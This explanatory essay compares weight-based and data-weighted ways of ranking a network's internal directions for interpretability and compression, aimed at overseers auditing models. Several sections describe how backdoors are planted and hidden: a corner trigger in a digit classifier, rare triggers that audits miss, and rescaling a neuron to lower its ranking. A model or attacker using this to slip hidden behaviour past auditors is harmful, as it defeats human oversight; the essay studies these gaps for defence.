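# Ranking a neural network's internal directions by weights or by data, and what each ranking can miss

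## What is being ranked, and why would an overseer rank it?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that uses numbers, called weights, set by training. A large model has many billions of weights, none chosen by a programmer, so people who want to inspect a trained network often begin by making it smaller. One way is to split the signals inside the network into separate directions, score each direction for importance, and set the low-scoring ones to zero. The score may depend only on the weights, or it may also depend on how strongly a set of inputs excites each direction and how strongly the later parts of the network respond.

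An overseer (anyone responsible for deciding whether a model is safe to use) who studies only the high-scoring directions learns nothing directly about the low-scoring ones. This is a safety concern because a harmful behaviour that appears on one input in a million might depend on directions that look unimportant on all the others. Checking whether this can happen requires some linear algebra, most of which can be shown with a two-by-two example.

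### Layers, directions and singular values

Each layer of a neural network passes the next an activation vector, an ordered list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large language model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call these vectors opaque to a human reader and train a second model to translate them into English. Researchers more often split the vector into components.

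A layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, a grid of numbers that training has fixed. Each row of the grid produces one output number: multiply the row's entries by the vector's entries in turn and add up the results. Real layers usually also include some simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Here is a matrix for a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

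```
W =  |  3.0   4.0 |
     |  0.8  -0.6 |
```

The vector (1, 0) goes in and (3, 0.8) comes out.

A direction is a vector of length one. Multiplying a signal and a direction entry by entry and adding the products measures how much of the signal lies along that direction. Subtracting that multiple of the direction from the signal removes that part. Each coordinate axis is a direction, so a single neuron counts as one, but other directions can be used too. For this matrix, a different pair is more convenient. The matrix maps the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (5, 0), which is five times as long, and the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 1), which has the same length.

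The singular value decomposition, or SVD, finds such pairs for any matrix. Picture every vector of length one going through W. The inputs form a circle and the outputs form an ellipse, and the SVD picks out the inputs that land on the ellipse's long and short axes. The stretch factors, 5 and 1 here, are the singular values. In a bigger matrix there are more of them, up to the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, and each comes with one input direction and one output direction. The layer then amounts to a list of independent channels. Each channel measures how much of the input lies along its input direction, multiplies by its singular value, and sends the result out along its output direction. Adding up all the channels gives back the original matrix exactly, so the splitting loses nothing. (It also explains nothing by itself. A direction with a large singular value need not correspond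 to any idea a person would recognise.)

Two measures of a matrix's size follow from its singular values. The Frobenius norm measures total size and is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For W it is √26, about 5.1, and the squared singular values also sum to 26. The operator norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. It equals the top singular value, which is 5 for W.

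Truncation keeps the highest-ranked directions and sets the others to zero. If we keep only the first channel of W, the top row stays (3, 4) and the bottom row becomes zeros. The difference between W and the truncated matrix has zeros on top and (0.8, −0.6) below, and its Frobenius and operator norms are both 1. The truncated matrix retains 25/26, or about 96%, of W's squared Frobenius norm, and no other single-channel matrix is closer to W in either norm.

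The truncated layer is a good approximation for many inputs, but the input (4, −3) gives (0, 5) in the original layer and (0, 0) in the truncated one. The 96% figure describes the matrix as a whole, and an input that lies along the discarded direction still loses everything.

### What data adds

Whether such inputs turn up depends on the data, which is usually summarized by the covariance matrix of the activations. To compute it, one subtracts the average activation vector from each activation vector that a dataset produces, then averages the product of each pair of coordinates. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries show which coordinates rise and fall together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, ordered from the direction along which the data varies most to the one along which it varies least.

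Suppose the layer receives four inputs, (4, −3), (−4, 3), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Their average is zero. The variance is 12.5 along (0.8, −0.6) and 0.5 along (0.6, 0.8), so the first principal component is the direction that W stretches least. Ranking by singular value puts (0.6, 0.8) first, while ranking by variance puts it second. The two directions tie when ranked by the size of the outputs they produce, because all four outputs have length 5.

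So "importance" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the purpose. A data-free ranking uses only the weights, while a data-weighted ranking also counts how strongly a chosen dataset excites each direction. The two can differ completely, even for a matrix with four entries. They can differ further once later layers are taken into account, since these may amplify a weak signal or suppress a strong one. The amount by which later layers amplify a direction's signal is its downstream gain.

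### Why not keep everything?

An overseer with a complete account of the network would not need to discard anything. For some years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned to produce such an account. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the team's long-term agenda as fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. The team has now moved much of its effort to work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

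This is decent but indirect evidence that a complete account is not close, since a team can also leave a project because something more pressing came up. The reasons Lindsey puts first are about urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside, and Claude and other systems have behaved badly in ways that need investigating now. Still, Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering". Since two such teams have moved away from that goal, an overseer who has to sign off on a model this year should not plan on having the full account.

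Some researchers are more optimistic. The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full understanding as a goal and points to progress in finding circuits (small sub-networks that carry out a task) that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the original network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together, and that most individual neurons are understandable as they stand, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata reports that in one family of image models, ordinary improvements in architecture raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost zero to 99 or 100%.

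Even if Cammarata is right, an overseer still has to read the neurons, and a person who spent one minute on each of a million neurons would need nearly two years without sleep. AI agents can do much of the reading, and Cammarata's programme relies on them, but somebody still has to decide what to look at first and when to stop. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons by what makes them fire and by what they contribute to the model's output, and the selected neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that have had extra training. The method doesn't set the other neurons to zero, but the overseer runs much the same risk of missing something as if it did, because nobody reads them.

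The cutoff is often less visible than in the two-by-two example. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that common analysis tools have their own cutoffs. Someone using principal components chooses how much variance to explain. Someone training a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation with a few of them, chooses the size of the dictionary. Either choice sets the finest detail the analysis can resolve. The tools aim at accurate reconstruction or human readability, and Greenspan and colleagues complain that neither aim guarantees anything about what the tools miss.

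### Backdoors and absent triggers

The best test of a cutoff is a behaviour that somebody has hidden on purpose, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which could be a phrase, a date, or a mark in the corner of a picture. Otherwise the model acts normally.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) planted a small backdoor in an image classifier trained on pictures of digits. They stamped a small black diamond in the upper-right corner of 10% of the training images and labelled each of these as a 9, whatever digit it showed. The finished model classified images with the diamond as 9s 96% of the time. Its accuracy on clean images was 85% in training and 81% in testing, so the usual performance figures did not reveal the attack. The researchers then compared versions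 of the model saved before and after the backdoor went in, and scored how well each similarity measure separated the two groups. Comparing the models' outputs on clean images gave a separation of 0.09, close to zero. The same comparison on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but the researchers note that this test requires already knowing the trigger.

Audit data, the inputs an overseer has when examining a model, may not contain a backdoor's trigger, and collecting more data is a weak remedy. If a behaviour that nobody planted occurs once in a million inputs, an audit of 10,000 ordinary inputs has about a 99% chance of missing it, but a hundred times more data would probably reveal it. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger and can pick something that never occurs in ordinary use. A five-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, far too many to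 find the trigger by guessing. A trigger that is rare during the audit can also become common afterwards, because the attacker can send it as often as they like.

### Information used, effect measured

Rankings of directions differ in the information they use. The narrowest use a single weight matrix, as the singular values of W do. Others use the weights of the whole network, so that a direction's score reflects what later layers do with it. Either kind can also use data. Each choice can miss something different. Weights cover every context, including those an overseer has never seen, which helps when the trigger is unknown. But they also cover contexts that never arise. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that components that never interact on real data can still have a large weight joining them, because many components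 pass through a space with too few dimensions. Earlier work had found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

Turner and colleagues count such a connection as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and they hope that removing interference will leave a simpler network to read. A connection that carries no signal over millions of tokens may well be interference, but it may also belong to a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in those tokens. An overseer cannot tell which it is from data that never activates the connection.

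An overseer also has to choose whether the score measures average or worst-case effect. For example, W and its truncated version might each receive 10,000 inputs, of which 9,999 are either (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.6, −0.8) and the last is (8, −6). The truncated version matches the original exactly on the first 9,999. On the last, it returns (0, 0) where the original returns (0, 10), an error twice as long as any of the other outputs. Yet the average squared error over all the inputs is 0.01, or 0.04% of the average squared output of about 25. An overseer whose sample left out the last input would measure no error at all.

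Every average depends on a set of inputs, the reference distribution, even when nobody states it. The Frobenius norm is computed from the weights alone, but its square equals the average squared output for inputs whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The operator norm measures the worst case, but only over inputs of a fixed length. Doubling the input doubles the error, so a worst-case claim needs a limit on which activations can occur and an argument about how later layers change the error.

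Greenspan and colleagues would like a guarantee that disturbances confined to the discarded directions, including "potentially catastrophic, low probability" ones, cannot change a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. They present this strict guarantee as an ideal and think a weaker, probabilistic version is reasonably achievable.

Reported results are mostly averages. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a result from the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss, the average error in predicting the next token, by only 2.9%. The same rise would result if every token became slightly harder to predict, or if 999 tokens in every 1,000 were unaffected and the loss on the remaining one rose by 29 times the average loss.

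## What does a ranking made from the weights alone measure?

Keeping one channel of the matrix W preserved 96% of its squared Frobenius norm. In 1936 Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved that truncating by singular value is the best possible choice of this kind, for a matrix of any size. Let M be a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on, and let M_k be the truncation that keeps its first k channels. The rank of a matrix is the number of its channels with a singular value above zero. By the Eckart–Young theorem, every matrix B of rank k or less satisfies

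```
‖M − B‖  ≥  ‖M − M_k‖  =  √( σ²_(k+1) + σ²_(k+2) + … )
```

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The same truncation is also a best choice in the operator norm, where the error equals σ_(k+1), the largest singular value left out.

This lets an overseer bound the error from truncation. If the largest discarded singular value is 0.5, truncation changes the layer's output by at most 0.5 per unit of input length. This bound holds for every input, which no sample of data could establish. But it covers only the layer's own output. If later layers multiply the lost signal by 100, the error in the final answer can reach 50 per unit of input length. The theorem's bound also depends on the scale of the matrix, which is partly arbitrary in a neural network.

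### The same function with different weights

Suppose someone divides every weight and bias in one layer by ten and multiplies every weight in the next layer by ten. If the non-linear step between them replaces negative numbers with zero, dividing its input by ten also divides its output by ten, so the two changes cancel and the network computes exactly the same function as before. But the norms of the weights in both layers have changed. The singular values of W have dropped from 5 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.1, so an overseer who ignores everything below 0.75 would discard the whole layer.

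A uniform factor at least leaves the order within W alone. Rescaling a single neuron does not. Multiply only the second row of W by ten, and divide by ten the weights that the next layer applies to that neuron's output:

```
W' =  |  3.0   4.0 |
      |  8.0  -6.0 |
```

The singular values are now 10 and 5. The direction (0.8, −0.6), which ranked last in W, ranks first in W', and the network's behaviour is again identical on every input.

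Training does not usually produce anything this lopsided, because most training includes a penalty on large weights that favours balanced scales. An attacker who supplies a finished model is under no such pressure, and could push a neuron down the ranking of one matrix without touching what the model does. (The neuron's outgoing weights would grow to compensate, so an overseer who ranked both matrices would have a chance of noticing.)

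When two matrices are applied in sequence with nothing non-linear between them, there is far more freedom to change the weights without changing what the network computes. *Decompositions*, a chapter of an online textbook on tensor methods for interpretability, explains that one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them. The two cancel, so the product stays the same, but each original matrix absorbs one of them and changes. Physicists call this gauge freedom. An analysis of the separate matrices therefore partly describes arbitrary details of how the network stores its function, and the usual remedy is to multiply the matrices together before ranking.

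### What single matrices have revealed

A model's attention heads copy information from one position in the input to another, and each head contains a pair of matrices of this type. The product of the pair, called the value-output matrix, determines what the head copies, while other weights determine where it copies from. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) computed singular vectors of value-output matrices in CLIP, a model that maps pictures and captions into a shared space. They studied the last four layers of its image half, which have 16 heads per layer and 64 channels per head. The shared space let them describe each output direction in words, as a mixture of a few dictionary concepts, without running any pictures through the model.

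Many of the mixtures make sense. The mixture for one head's top direction included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", and the mixture for another's included several kinds of red. When the researchers replaced the real directions in the last layer with these mixtures, classification accuracy barely changed.

They also tested whether the directions do what their names suggest, using pictures of birds on misleading backgrounds, such as a water bird on land. They zeroed the singular values of channels whose concepts related to backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the worst-performing group of pictures. Removing the same number of channels at random lowered both figures slightly.

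This is good evidence that singular vectors can be useful units, but it doesn't support ranking them by singular value, because a language model chose which channels to remove by reading their descriptions. Gentile and colleagues note in a footnote that a channel's real contribution also depends on how well the inputs line up with the direction it reads and how strongly the head attends to them.

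### Bilinear layers

The non-linear step in an ordinary layer is harder to handle, since no matrix describes it. A bilinear layer does without that step. It applies two matrices L and R to the same input, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and mixes the products with a third matrix D:

```
y = D( (Lx) ⊙ (Rx) )
```

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Every output is then a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates. For any chosen output direction, the weights of that sum form a square table Q, the interaction matrix, and the output along the direction is xᵀQx. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, one can average each entry of Q with its mirror image without changing any output. The resulting symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and the output becomes

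```
xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …
```

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) ranks the eigenvectors of Q by the absolute value of their eigenvalues. Keeping the top k eigenvectors and their eigenvalues gives the closest rank-k matrix to Q, by the Eckart–Young theorem.

A layer that computes the product x₁x₂ has an eigenvalue of ½ along the direction where x₁ and x₂ are equal, and −½ along the direction where they are opposite. The input (1, 1) lies wholly along the first direction and produces an output of 1. The input (1, 0) lies equally along both, and their contributions cancel to give 0. So the layer works like an AND gate, which responds only when both inputs are present.

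Pearce and colleagues found nearly this arrangement in a small language model trained on children's stories. One of its features promotes positive words after a negated negative one, as in "not bad". The interaction matrix for that feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A word's sentiment alone excites both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, and adding a negation breaks the balance. If only one of the two eigenvectors were kept, the feature would also respond to each input separately. In the x₁x₂ example, keeping only the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue gives 0.25 on (1, 0) instead of 0.

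On handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues kept a handful of eigenvectors per digit and lost about 0.01% in accuracy. In larger language models, two eigenvectors approximated most of the features they examined, with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. Correlations on other inputs were generally lower. The analysis also needed a list of output directions to start from. The ten classes supply this list for the digits, but for the language models the researchers took the directions from sparse autoencoders trained on data, so those results don't come from the weights alone.

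The most relevant result for an overseer comes from a digit model trained without any safeguard against overfitting, whose eigenvectors put visible weight on some pixels around the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used that pattern to build a mask, without any training or trial runs, confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images. Adding the mask made the model misclassify digits. A ranking that weighted each pixel by how often it is active in the data would have put those pixels near the bottom.

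### Connections that never carry a signal

The weights also contain many connections that never matter, as the unused ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) checked weight-based connections against what happens on real prompts. They used transcoders, which imitate a layer of a language model with a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. An earlier feature's influence on a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the weights. The researchers treated this number as meaningful only if it was much larger than the others. They then gave the model each word that the connections pointed to, by itself, and kept the word only if the later feature responded.

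One feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all". Two of its connections from earlier features were strong both in the weights and on a real prompt ("The team completed all"). But the words with the strongest direct connections to the feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activated it. Another feature responds to insect larvae on plants, yet one of its strongest connections was to a feature about questions and FAQ pages.

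The check can also reject a real connection. One feature responds to Python code for drawing graphs, and the weights connect it strongly to an earlier feature for words like "plots". The word "plots" alone doesn't activate the Python feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues could not tell from this whether the connection is noise or works only inside code. An overseer looking for a trigger likewise can't tell whether a connection that fails the check is noise or works only in certain contexts.

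Descriptions written from the weights alone passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining features are not all failures of the weights-only method, because many of them depend on context, and descriptions written from the inputs that activate them were also poor.

### Ranking directions across the whole network

Single-matrix methods leave out the downstream gain. Bilinear layers make it possible to include that gain, because a stack of them uses only multiplication and addition. One bilinear layer computes products of two input coordinates, two layers compute products of up to four, and three layers compute products of up to eight. The whole network is therefore a polynomial, and its coefficients form a tensor, a grid of numbers with more than two indices. For a three-layer network that is 256 units wide, the tensor has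 256⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, entries for each output. That is too many to store, but the tensor's structure allows exact calculations on it without writing it out.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses this to rank the directions at every connection between layers by their contribution to the whole tensor. The algorithm's three steps are orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

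Orthogonalisation removes the arbitrary scales. Starting at the input, the algorithm flattens each layer's tensor into a wide matrix and splits it into two factors, R and Q. The rows of Q have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and R holds all the stretching and mixing. The layer keeps Q, and R moves into the next layer, where it enters twice because a bilinear layer uses its input twice. At the end, every layer except the last has a standard scale, and the final matrix holds everything left over. The standardised layers then cancel when one multiplies the network by its own mirror image to compute a norm, a practical benefit described in *Orthogonalisation*, from the same online textbook.

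Diagonalisation then runs from the output back towards the input. At each connection, the algorithm computes a Gram matrix, a square table of how strongly each hidden direction, and each pair of directions, contributes to the final output through everything after the connection. Everything before the connection has already cancelled out of the calculation. The table's eigenvectors are the ranked directions, and each eigenvalue is how much of the network's squared norm passes along its direction. *Diagonalisation*, the textbook's next chapter, contrasts this ranking with the one the first step can provide, which reflects only local importance.

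Truncation keeps the top-ranked directions at each connection and rewrites the layers on either side to use only those directions, so the result is a smaller network of the same type.

In a two-matrix example, W feeds U, which multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10. Splitting W gives a Q with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and an R that multiplies the two coordinates by 5 and 1. Moving R into U gives a matrix that multiplies them by 0.5 and 10. Its Gram matrix has 0.25 and 100 on the diagonal, so the second direction carries 99.8% of the squared norm and ranks first, although it ranks last by the singular values of W. Dividing W by ten and multiplying U by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, because R also shrinks by a factor of ten, which cancels the change in U.

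### The error bound and the street digits

Dooms and colleagues also bound the damage that truncation does, following a standard proof for tree-shaped tensor networks. If one writes out every copy of every layer, a network with L bilinear layers has 2^(L+1) − 1 places where a cut takes effect. For three layers that makes 15. If the directions removed at each place carry at most ε²/15 of the squared norm, the truncated tensor χ' differs from the original χ by

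```
‖χ − χ'‖  ≤  ε ‖χ‖
```

To keep the total error within 10% of the norm, we can discard at most about 0.07% of the squared norm at each place. This limit roughly halves with each added layer.

A ranking made from the weights alone measures changes in the network's coefficients. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work. Such a bound is hard to derive from the coefficients because a network that multiplies eight copies of its input together can turn a small change in coefficients into a large change in output.

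They tried the algorithm on a three-layer network trained to read house numbers in SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from street photographs. The network reached about 85% accuracy, while an ordinary network of the same depth reached 87.3% and a purely linear model only 23%. Removing about 70% of the dimensions cost no accuracy, and removing about 90% cost a little. The researchers also compared the number of directions that effectively carry the norm at each connection, though they give no formula for this count:

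| Connection | Ranking each matrix separately | Ranking across the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding (the first linear map) | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The last row shows most clearly why the separate ranking is misleading. The network has ten outputs, one per digit, so at most ten directions after layer 3 can affect them. The separate ranking's count of 229 can therefore only reflect how the network stores its function.

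The effective counts in the right-hand column, such as 2.1, are small partly because the network has a constant 1 appended to its input. Products with this constant make up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices. Without the constant direction, the effective count is about 14 at every connection, which is still a large reduction from 83 or more.

Although the ranking used no data, the evidence that the discarded 70% is harmless comes from accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so it covers only pictures like those. After about 90% of the dimensions were removed, the loss dipped before it rose. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the network may consist of a backbone that generalises plus a long tail of spurious correlations. If so, the lowest-ranked directions hold correlations that the network learned from its training data, and these could include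 a backdoor, which is a spurious correlation that somebody planted on purpose.

Nobody can yet apply the algorithm to a typical commercial language model. Its running time grows with the fourth power of a layer's width and its memory use with the third, so a layer 4,096 units wide would require storing about 70 billion numbers. The algorithm also requires bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues found that these perform as well as standard layers given equal training time and marginally worse given equal data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that they perform worse than the best standard layers in some settings, and proposes a modified layer to close the gap. A survey, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), ranks interpretability as less developed than every other use of such methods except tokenization, the splitting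 of text into pieces.

### The inputs hidden in a data-free score

A norm of the whole network is an average over some set of inputs, just as the norm of a single matrix is. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, whose similarity measure picked up the black-diamond backdoor from weights alone, worked out which average their kind of score contains. Take two bilinear layers that each have one output, with symmetric interaction matrices A and B. Draw every input coordinate independently from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance one. Then

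```
average of (xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)  =  2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A) tr(B)
```

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of A and B, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The right side can be computed from the weights alone, even though the left side describes behaviour on infinitely many random inputs. Setting B equal to A gives the average squared output. Higher-degree polynomials follow the same pattern with more trace terms.

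So a data-free score of this kind does have a reference distribution: Gaussian noise that excites every direction equally and independently.

The plain Frobenius norm, which Dooms and colleagues use for their ranking, is a different score from the average squared output on Gaussian inputs. The two agree for a single matrix, but they can differ for a bilinear layer because the average squared output includes a trace term. For example, the outputs x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² have interaction matrices with the same Frobenius norm, √2, but their average squared outputs are 8 and 4. Both outputs have the same variance, but the sum has an average of 2 and the difference an average of 0, and the trace term adds the square of that average. In 256 dimensions, the trace term can make one output's average square 129 times as high as that of another output with the same Frobenius norm.

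The Frobenius norm also has a reference distribution, in which each copy of x is replaced by a separate random input. A three-layer network would then receive eight unrelated inputs at once, whereas a real one always receives eight copies of the same input. For deep networks, the step-by-step procedure that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe also contains no trace terms. It corrects for the order of the two inputs within each layer but does not reproduce the full Gaussian average.

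How much the choice matters depends on the data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small one-layer models to pick the second largest of four numbers, using nine kinds of input. They compared the weight-based similarity of pairs of models with the similarity of their outputs. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight of the nine kinds but fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10. In that case, the fourth number was almost never the answer. As a result, many of the weights had no influence on the output, but the weight-based similarity still included them.

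Eight out of nine is encouraging, but lists of four numbers are an easy test. The activations inside a language model leave far more of the available space empty, which makes them more like the ninth case. When the team presented the work on an internet forum, a commenter raised this point, arguing that for language models a disproportionate share of any measured difference would come from behavior on random strings, which nobody cares about. One of the researchers replied that the method is meant to show such differences. The general formula also contains an adjustable metric, a table of weights that determines which directions count, and the researcher suggested that users could insert the covariance of whatever dataset they care about.

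For everyday comparisons the commenter seems right, since two models that differ only on gibberish are the same to their users. The reply is stronger for an overseer, because a trigger may well look like gibberish, and a score that excites every direction equally at least doesn't penalize rare directions, though it doesn't favor dangerous ones either. Including a dataset's covariance in the score removes the gibberish but also gives up that protection, because a direction along which the dataset never varies scores zero, however large its weights.

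## What changes when directions are weighted by data?

In return for that lost protection, a score that includes a dataset's covariance measures the error that truncation causes on that dataset. Suppose someone replaces a layer's weight matrix W with a truncated version W′. For an input x, the output changes by (W − W′)x. Averaging the squared length of this change over the dataset gives

```
average of ‖(W − W′)x‖²  =  ‖(W − W′) Σ^(1/2)‖²
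```

with the Frobenius norm on the right. Σ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. (It is the covariance matrix without the step of subtracting the average input, so the two agree when the inputs average to zero.) Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. When Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the ranking is the same as the data-free one.

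To find the best W′ of rank r, write M for WΣ^(1/2). Multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change a matrix's rank, so the task is to find the closest rank-r matrix to M. The Eckart–Young theorem already solves that problem:

```
M   =  W Σ^(1/2)               apply the weighting
M_r =  first r channels of M   truncate as usual
W′  =  M_r Σ^(−1/2)            undo the weighting
```

The average squared error is the sum of the squared singular values that the second step drops. The resulting W′ computes the original output and then keeps only the r output directions along which the layer's outputs are largest on the dataset.

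Take a layer with two channels, A and B, whose input signals are uncorrelated and average to zero:

| Direction | Singular value | Input variance | Score from weights alone | Score with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The data-free score is the squared singular value, and the data-weighted score multiplies it by the variance. Channel A has the higher data-free score, 9 to 1, but B has the higher data-weighted score, 4 to 0.09. Keeping only A loses 98% of the average squared output on this dataset, while keeping only B loses 2%.

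That is a strong reason to keep B, as long as future inputs resemble the dataset and no trigger produces a strong signal along A.

In a real layer, the singular directions of W may not line up with the directions along which the data vary. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the two in several language models. In one layer of BERT, an early language model, singular directions at both ends of the ranking had overlaps above 0.5 with a principal component of the activations, while those in the middle had much lower overlaps. Two random directions in that 768-dimensional space would typically overlap by about 0.04. Each overlap is the direction's best match with any principal component, including weak ones, so the result doesn't show that directions with small singular values carry strong signals, as B does. It does suggest that the bottom of a data-free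 ranking contains learned structure.

### Plain and weighted truncation at equal size

Most of the measurements come from engineers who want smaller models, and their compression percentages count parameters, not channels. Truncating a layer saves memory only if one stores the result as two thin matrices. For a square matrix with d rows, each channel then takes 2d numbers, while the full matrix takes d². A layer compressed by 20% therefore has room for only 40% of its channels and loses the other 60%.

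The first data-weighted method of this kind for large language models, *ASVD* (2023), scales each input coordinate by its average absolute size. In a test that kept 95% of LLaMA-7B's parameters and searched for the best rank in each layer, perplexity was 136 with plain truncation and 5.78 with ASVD. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

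ASVD treats the coordinates separately and so ignores correlations between them. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which dropping ASVD's smallest singular value, 0.1, causes an error of 1.1, while dropping a larger one, 0.9, causes an error of 0.7. The paper's own method uses the full second-moment matrix, as in the derivation above, but replaces Σ^(1/2) with a triangular matrix S satisfying SSᵀ = Σ, which leads to the same W′. Engineers call this whitening because the rescaled inputs S⁻¹x have the same mean square in every direction, like white noise.

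A recent comparison by Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *LACE-SVD*, covers four models, each with 20% fewer parameters. The perplexities are for WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Method | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 10.86 | 5.47 | 5.25 | 6.78 |
| Plain SVD | 66,275 | 18,192 | 159,627 | 18,644 |
| FWSVD (gradients) | 14,559 | 2,360 | 6,357 | 2,758 |
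| ASVD (size of each coordinate) | 82.00 | 10.10 | 13.72 | 16.23 |
| SVD-LLM (full second moments) | 16.04 | 8.50 | 10.21 | 8.41 |
| LACE-SVD | 15.39 | 7.54 | 8.46 | 7.91 |

Plain truncation leaves these models unusable. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of 32,000, a fifth of the truncated model's. Like SVD-LLM, LACE-SVD starts from whitening, but it then chooses a separate rank for each layer and corrects some of the accumulated error, so its lead over SVD-LLM isn't due to weighting.

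The contrast might be less stark elsewhere, for two reasons. Plain truncation damages small models most. When Wang and colleagues used it to remove 20% of the parameters from four sizes of LLaMA, perplexity was 20,061 at 7 billion parameters, 946 at 13 billion, 54 at 30 billion and 11.27 at 65 billion. (The plain-SVD row in the table repeats their 2024 figures exactly, so Liu, Hao and colleagues probably didn't rerun it.) The weighted methods also took their second moments from WikiText-2, the same source as the test. But the shared source can't explain most of the gap, because on C4, a collection of web pages, Wang and colleagues measured perplexities of 18,800 for plain truncation of LLaMA-7B and 15.84 for SVD-LLM.

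*Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (Khilar, 2026) tested more directly which error predicts damage. Khilar truncated one attention matrix in each of the 24 layers of Pythia 1.4B to a quarter of its full rank, in nine configurations. The rank correlation with perplexity was +0.97 for the error in the layers' outputs and −0.43 for the error in the weights. One configuration came 37% closer to the original weights than per-layer truncation, but its perplexity was 159, compared with 50 for SVD-LLM.

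The negative correlation probably doesn't generalise, since most of the nine configurations were variants of one method. Output error is also an imperfect guide, since a second version of SVD-LLM had 7% less output error than the first but a perplexity of 60.

### Weighting by the effect on the loss

Output error counts every output direction equally, although later layers may amplify some and discard others. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) raises this objection to whitening and instead scores each singular value by its effect on the model's loss.

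A common way to bring in the downstream gain uses gradients. For each token, one computes the gradient δ, a list of how fast the loss changes as each of the layer's outputs changes. A small output error e changes the loss by about δ·e. Averaging the square of this over the data, and treating gradients and inputs as unrelated, gives the score

```
‖G^(1/2) (W − W′) Σ^(1/2)‖²
```

where G is the second-moment matrix of the gradients. The solution has the same form as before: truncate G^(1/2)WΣ^(1/2), then undo both weightings. If the average squared gradient is 100 along A's output and 1 along B's, A's score rises from 0.09 to 9 while B's stays at 4, and A ranks first again.

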